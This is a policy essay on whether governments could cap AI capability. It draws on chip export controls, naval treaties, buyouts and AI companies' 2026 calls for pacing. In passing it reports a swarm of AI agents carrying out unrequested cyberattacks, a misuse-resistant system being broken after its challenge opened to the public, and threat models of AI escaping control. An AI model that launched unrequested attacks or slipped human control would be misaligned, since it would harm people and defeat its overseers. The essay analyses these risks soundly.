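The United States limits the performance of AI chips that companies may sell to China, where customers badly want faster ones. As recently as 2022, Nvidia earned more there than in the United States, according to The Wire China. In October of that year, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The processing score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

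Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had connections of exactly 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, which was an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, which scored more than three times the processing threshold but remained legal because its connections were also slow.

The slower connections were a modest obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by writing software that made better use of them. Scher had suggested enforcing an AI cap by slowing the connections between groups of chips, but that limit would presumably have to be far stricter than the one DeepSeek overcame to work.

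In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection threshold, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rules. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its processing score was only about 2,370, but its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, so it ran trained models well. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to stay within the limit but still enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". But she said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

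The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. It refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer chip, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that China's market for AI chips could be worth $50 billion by 2026, so the company had good reason to keep asking for permission to sell there. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the decision to Nvidia's "relentless lobbying".

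The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) sets the current rule. Officials consider applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory runs at less than 6,500 GB/s. Faster chips face a presumption of refusal. The seller must show that its shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of what it has sold to American users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

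| Rule | Main threshold | Chips that stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and connections of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, with lower limits for small, dense chips | H20 |
| January 2026 | Score of 21,000 or memory of 6,500 GB/s | H200 (about 15,800), AMD's MI325X (about 20,900) |

The MI325X is within half a percent of the 2026 threshold, and the rule mentions it by name. Officials probably chose that threshold to allow a product that already existed, much as the naval negotiators based their cruiser limit on British ships.

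Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and officials approved 879,000 of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The official in charge of the export rules had pressed staff to clear H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. American prosecutors also announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

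In November, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips. The company had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its data centre revenue. Chinese companies still want advanced chips, but Beijing has pressed them to buy from domestic manufacturers. The limit has cost Nvidia less than a worldwide one would, because the company could sell its best chips everywhere else. Even so, the American government changed its rules repeatedly in little more than three years.

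### How producers respond to a limit

| Industry | Limit | What lay above it | Producers' response | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Larger ships already on order | 10,000-ton cruisers, aircraft carriers | Expired at the end of 1936 |
| Civil aircraft | Mach 1 over the United States | Concorde and planned rivals | Supersonic flights over sea, quieter designs | In force since 1973, repeal proposed |
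| Uranium | About 5% for power reactors, 20% for most other civilian uses | Fuel for submarines, material for bombs | Reactor designs at 19.75% | Mostly holds for companies; Iran passed its own cap in 2019 |
| Driftnets | 2.5 km | Nets of 48 km or more | Other fishing gear, some illegal nets | In force since the end of 1992 |
| AI chips for China | Processing score, plus connection or memory speed | Nvidia's best chips | A800, H800 and H20 | Tightened in 2023, relaxed in 2026 |

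When products cluster just below a limit, that is good evidence that the limit is holding producers back. Navies built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons, and AI developers would probably plan training runs just under any compute cap. That would not defeat the cap, but it would leave no margin for error if the drafters had set it too high.

Producers also put more effort into improving whatever the limit doesn't cover. Under a compute cap, they would work on better training data and methods, as Finke points out. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research too. The naval negotiators faced the same problem with cruisers, and each new rule needed another round of talks.

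Pressure to raise a limit tends to grow once somebody has exceeded it or has a product waiting just above it. After Japan left the naval treaty system, the United States, Britain and France raised their battleship limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. The processing score that qualifies a chip for individual review is now more than four times the original threshold. Finke expects that if an AI treaty stated in advance the conditions for relaxing its limits, companies would work hard to meet them whether or not the underlying danger had gone.

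Finke thinks that limiting dangerous abilities directly, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, may avoid this problem. The FAA is trying something similar by replacing its speed limit with a noise limit. The FAA can check noise by measuring air pressure on the ground, but Finke concedes that nobody has yet defined levels of AI capability well enough to withstand developers who want to get round the definition.

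### Do customers want what lies above the limit?

Customers' demand for the forbidden product explains the five outcomes fairly well. Power companies had no use for highly enriched uranium, and fish buyers had no interest in long nets. Some passengers would have paid to fly faster, but too few for most airlines to want Concorde. These three limits have lasted for decades with modest enforcement. Navies and Chinese technology companies did want products that exceeded the limits, and their suppliers tested the limits almost at once.

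Two cases don't fit the pattern. Iran broke a limit that no commercial customer wanted to break, and the battleship limit held for 14 years although every major navy would have liked larger ships. Demand also depends partly on the rules. If supersonic flight over land had been legal since 1973, manufacturers might have spent fifty years making it cheaper, and more passengers might now want it. Judging from only five cases, demand helps predict how hard companies will resist a limit, but it is a poor guide to what governments will do.

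Demand for AI appears to keep rising with capability, with no obvious point at which customers have enough. Part of the reason is that small improvements in reliability make much longer tasks possible. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an error at any step ruins the result, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A customer who would never trust the first model with the task might pay well for the second, and would then want an even more reliable model for 1,000-step tasks.

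Some uses will stop benefiting from better models. A company that needs routine letters translated, for example, will gain nothing from a better model once the translations are good enough. But no such limit is in sight for software, scientific research and business strategy, which are among the most valuable things an AI company could sell.

Advocates of a ban can reply that buyers would not want systems they could not control, just as farmers had no use for a pesticide as deadly as VX. If buyers believed that systems above the limit were uncontrollable, the limit would need little enforcement against companies, as with reactor fuel.

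This reply holds for a system that everyone knows is uncontrollable. But buyers of AI would be unsure whether a system could be controlled, and they would not bear all the harm from a mistake. Passengers willingly flew on Concorde even though people on the ground objected to the noise. An uncontrollable superintelligence would harm its owner too, but most of its victims would have had no part in buying it.

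The first user would probably be the company that built it, and its shareholders could accept a surprisingly large risk. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and expects to gain $200 billion by using a new system, but would lose everything if the system escaped control. Counting only money, the gamble pays on average when the chance of disaster, p, satisfies:

(1 − p) × $200 billion > p × $1 trillion

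This holds for any p below one in six. The company's leaders would also die, so they should be far more cautious than this calculation implies. But they would be cautious only if they believed the risk was real, and a company that put it at 1% might well go ahead. A government that feared a rival's system might accept an even higher risk.

Where drafters put the line also matters. Few customers would want a system able to overpower humanity, but the compute cap in MIRI's draft is well below what was used to train models that people already pay for. Uranium regulators have a much easier task because they can draw a line at 20% enrichment, where ordinary commercial demand has already faded and a practical bomb still needs further enrichment. They can also measure whether a sample is over the line. Nobody has found a level of AI capability at which customers have stopped paying for more but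 the danger has not yet begun.

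## What could lead companies and rival governments to accept a cap?

Payment could persuade some owners of data centres and chips to accept a cap, but no government has bought out an industry worth as much as AI. The leading AI companies asked governments for limits in 2026, and some of those limits would suit their business. But they asked only for slower progress, and their share prices depend on progress continuing. The American and Chinese governments have both acknowledged dangers from AI, but neither has offered to cap its own companies.

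### Paying the losers

In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay four utilities €2.43 billion over its exit from nuclear power, including €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, a Swedish state company. Germany had extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, then reversed the decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. In 2016 its constitutional court ruled that the state owed the companies some compensation for money they had spent in reliance on the extension, and for electricity that a 2002 law had entitled them to generate but that they could no longer produce before the new shutdown dates. The court awarded nothing for the loss of the extra years. As part of the settlement, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's claim for about €4.7 billion before an international tribunal.

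Germany's coal exit cost more. A 2020 law promised the two main lignite companies €4.35 billion (€2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG) to close their plants by 2038. Owners of hard coal plants bid for closure payments in auctions that favoured those who asked for the least. The government also promised the mining regions up to €40 billion, about nine times what it promised the lignite companies. An AI cap would need less regional aid because data centres employ few people.

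The largest buyout, a shameful one, went to slave owners. When Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted them £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending and roughly 5% of national output. Officials valued the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the cash covered less than half. The owners recovered much of the rest in labour, since most of the roughly 800,000 people freed had to keep working for them as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The freed people received nothing. Slave owners had many supporters in Parliament, and the money helped end their resistance to abolition.

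The German sums are tiny beside spending on AI. Nvidia sells about $1.2 billion of data centre products a day, so the nuclear settlement equals about two and a half days of its sales and the lignite payments about four. The British payment is closer in scale. An equivalent payment today, five per cent of American output, would be about $1.6 trillion, a little less than Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic would be worth $544 billion if it quadrupled its revenue with existing models. Compensating Anthropic's shareholders alone for the difference would cost about $1.2 trillion.

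No court in these cases made a government pay for growth that investors merely hoped for. A cheaper scheme could cover what companies have already spent or must spend under contracts signed before the cap. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year, an amount the American government could afford.

Expecting compensation can also make the problem worse. If developers believe that governments will pay for whatever they have built, they have less reason to hold back, and each new data centre increases the cost to governments. Governments could avoid this by announcing early that they would compensate only for investments made before a certain date.

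The North Pacific fur seal treaty of 1911 compensated the countries that stood to lose from a hunting ban with a share of the gains. Canadian and Japanese crews were shooting seals in the open sea. Many of the seals sank before the crews could recover them, and many of those killed were nursing or pregnant females. The United States and Russia owned the main breeding islands, where hunters could take surplus males without shrinking the herd. Under the treaty, all four countries banned hunting at sea. The United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15% of the skins they took on land, and Japan, which had a small breeding island of its own, gave 10% to each of the others. The United States also paid $200,000 in advance to both Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada. The herd recovered, and the treaty lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941.

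This bargain paid for itself because hunting at sea destroyed so many of the animals the hunters were competing for. A cap on AI would produce no extra sales to share. It could save companies some of the money they spend on outdoing one another, and its advocates believe it would also prevent human extinction, but nobody can pay compensation out of that benefit. Richer countries would have to find the money elsewhere, as they did for the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund.

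### When would the law require payment?

American law probably wouldn't require the government to pay AI companies for forbidding more capable models. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If the government seized chips, it would owe the owners the chips' value, because the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about raisins that this protection covers goods as well as land. But a cap would mostly limit what owners could do with property they kept. In such cases, courts usually weigh how much the owner lost, how much the rule interfered with the expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took.

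Companies have often lost claims for compensation over bans. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned beer. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) it upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even ones that traders had acquired legally, and called the loss of future profits a "slender reed" on which to rest a compensation claim. In 2002 it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

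A rule that removes all economic value from land normally requires compensation, but the court that established this principle in 1992 also said that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. AI companies would have an even weaker claim if their chips could still run existing models. A data centre owner might have the strongest claim if inspectors ordered everything switched off for years because they could not verify what the data centre was doing. A company could also sue if the cap broke a specific promise the government had made to it.

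Foreign investors can sometimes also take a government to an international tribunal, because many investment treaties allow claims over expropriation or unfair treatment. Vattenfall brought its claim against Germany this way. But tribunals have often accepted rules that apply to everyone and protect the public. In 2005 one rejected a $970 million claim by the Canadian company Methanex over California's ban on a petrol additive, partly because nobody had promised the company that the rules would stay the same. Singapore's state investors in Anthropic could probably bring a claim under their country's trade agreement with the United States, but they would face the same difficulty.

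Owners have a weaker claim to compensation if they were warned that a ban might come. A Dutch court ruled in 2022 that the Netherlands owed RWE and Uniper nothing for banning coal power from 2030, because the companies could have foreseen such a rule and had years to adapt. People who buy AI shares today can read about the risk of regulation in the prospectus. Compensation for a cap would therefore be mostly a political choice, and governments could set the terms.

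### Why leading companies might want limits

Some companies would support a limit without payment because it helps them. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they closed the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for the bans, and the bootleggers had a reason to reward politicians who acted on it.

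Cigarettes are a closer parallel. In 1969 American tobacco companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law so that they could act together. Congress itself banned the advertisements from January 1971. The companies' advertising spending fell by about 30% that year, sales kept rising, and broadcasters no longer had to give free time to anti-smoking messages. Each company had been advertising largely to stop the others from taking its customers, so a ban that applied to all of them saved them money.

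AI developers could benefit in the same way. Suppose two of them each earn $50 billion a year before research costs, and a new model costs $30 billion to build. If both build one, neither gains customers and each keeps $20 billion. If only one does, it takes $35 billion of income from its rival and ends up with $55 billion, leaving the rival with $15 billion. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, but if the law stopped them both, each would keep $50 billion.

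They would earn that much only until slower rivals caught up. If the resulting price war left the leaders with less than $20 billion each, they would have been better off racing. An expensive licence keeps newcomers out, and a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leaders' advantage for longer than a fixed ceiling, which eventually removes it. An incumbent that cares only about profit should therefore favour licences and a slower pace over a ban.

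Antitrust law may stop the companies from agreeing on a limit among themselves. American courts treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal agreement to pause could fall under that rule. Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

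A company may pause by itself, but rivals can then overtake it. Felstead also considers having each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all to pause if any company's model failed a test. He finds this easier to defend legally, though not safe, because one company's failure would still hold back the others' products. Verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. The companies would risk triple damages and lawsuits by individual states, which federal officials could not prevent.

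If Congress required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, most of this problem would disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if they hope it will hurt their competitors.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The letter argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

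Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking an arrangement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

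On 30 November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), its main proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

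Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its existing models from theft and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he considered this delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, about a fifth of the wait he wants the law to require.

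OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, written with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen. This proposal is closer to a cap than Amodei's plan is, but it assumes that companies will build superintelligence.

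David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of compliance and small ones cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan with letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations in June, when Amodei first proposed letting the government block deployments.

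The criticism has some force. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Lawmakers could address Sacks's point about costs by exempting developers below a certain size or amount of compute. VandeHei and Allen report the usual objection that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove the safeguards. But a rule that covered small models would keep out the competitors that incumbents fear.

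Evidence like Anthropic's six-week delay can't settle what motivates its executives. The company bore a cost that its competitors did not, which doesn't fit pure self-interest, but the cost was small for such a rich company, and the delay made the call for regulation more credible. In Yandle's theory the executives' motives hardly matter, since a law can pass with support from both people who believe in it and people who profit from it.

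In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want superintelligence they could agree not to build it, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". But on Felstead's reading of the law, the companies might need that waiver to make such an agreement legally. Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, but that lets victims sue only after a product has harmed them, so it would be little use against a disaster that might leave no one alive to bring a case.

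The AI industry's political spending has gone to both sides of the argument about regulation. Leading the Future, a group that Brockman helped to launch and that opposes strict AI regulation, spent money against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Neither group was campaigning for a ban. Brockman went from financing opposition to strict rules to co-writing a call for limits in little more than a year.

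### Slowing down compared with stopping

Slowing AI progress would affect an AI company very differently from a ban, though advocates of the two can sound alike.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What happens to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Government help in developing ways to slow automated AI research | Not addressed |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside checks, waits of 60 to 90 days, power to block training | Allowed, but later |
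| OpenAI's memo | Shared limits, with proof of safeguards before each step up | Allowed up to each limit |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | No development without scientific consensus and public support | Forbidden until then |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A ban, plus a pause on other advanced AI | Forbidden permanently |

The last of these would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). Sanders drew the contrast with the companies himself, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

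If a developer produces a new generation of models every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would stretch that to eight or nine months and cut the pace by a quarter to a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Shareholders would still get most of the growth they paid for, but later. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a one-year delay reduces the value of profits by about 9%. A ban would eliminate the profits that depend on more capable models.

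Support for pacing is therefore poor evidence that companies would accept a ban, though it might make a ban easier to adopt later. Any cap would need outside evaluators and a legal power to block training. An AI company that has told Congress its models could escape human control will also find it harder to argue that a stricter law is absurd.

Some of the companies' employees want to go further than their leaders. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think the most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees have power that shareholders don't, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers.

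### Governments and their champions

A government that wanted to cap its AI companies would still worry about handing the lead to a rival. Whether it would accept a cap that applied to both depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it values winning the race at 1, puts the loss from an uncontrollable superintelligence at 9, and thinks the chance of losing control is p. If the rival has verifiably stopped, carrying on alone is worth:

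(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

This is negative if p is above 10%, so a government that thinks the risk is that high would rather stop if its rival does. But if the rival has not stopped, a government that stops alone faces much of the same danger and also loses the race. It will probably carry on even if it thinks the risk is far higher than 10%. Two frightened governments can therefore keep racing because neither can check that the other has stopped. If either thinks the risk is below 10%, verification alone won't be enough.

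Trade and shared benefits can lower that threshold. If a country that accepts the cap receives benefits worth 0.5 on the same scale, it prefers to stop whenever the risk is above 5%. A penalty of 0.5 for breaking the cap has the same effect. The penalty would have to take effect while the country was still building its system, because a government that already had a working superintelligence might not care about sanctions.

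The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, although five members kept their weapons and many of the others still resent it. An AI treaty could similarly share the technology's benefits by offering its members cheap use of existing models, or the medical discoveries that come from them. Sharing would be harder between the United States and China, since each fears that whatever it shares will help the other's armed forces.

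American officials have not moved far towards a cap. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

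Chinese statements have been more alarmed. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published in November in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, the government's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Neither was an offer to stop. China also has less to lose by talking about limits, since a pause would slow the leader first and Finke estimates that China's best models are about seven months behind the American ones.

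There has been some cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose government would not back a ban, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed it. But a principle that nobody disputes is much easier to sign than a limit on training.

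Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. These aims are in tension because the controls are meant to keep China behind. Beijing could see a cap combined with them as a way to make second place permanent, much as Japan came to see its smaller naval allowance. A cap at a level both countries had already reached would be easier to accept. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but that offer becomes less valuable as Chinese companies make better chips.

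### Conditions for lifting a cap

Companies and governments would accept a cap more readily if they could see how it might end. Finke examined how an agreement limiting training compute should set out its own ending. He looked at eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. Most explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, but he found that none stated the conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

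Finke warns that companies would target any condition for lifting the cap, and that opponents of AI might try to keep the cap after it was no longer needed. If the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, somebody could stage an incident to prolong the cap. A panel of experts might be harder to fool, but governments would dislike giving it the final decision, and its members could disagree about which risks mattered.

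Technical tests are also easier to pass than they look. Finke describes a system designed to resist misuse. In 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days after its developers opened the challenge to the public. A company that knew the test in advance could train its model to pass without fixing weaknesses the test didn't cover.

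A fixed end date leaves less room for argument about whether the condition has been met, but it also gives lobbyists a date to concentrate their efforts on. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement runs for five years while a new organisation works out what safe development would require. If members cannot agree on those requirements by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large data centre. Finke would drop this exit if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

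Postponing the conditions would make the agreement easier to sign, since governments could begin without first settling what counts as safe. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, one government could end the cap after five years by refusing, and its AI companies would have had all that time to persuade it. The whaling moratorium instead continues by default. That rule protects a cap much better, which would also make companies and governments more reluctant to accept it.
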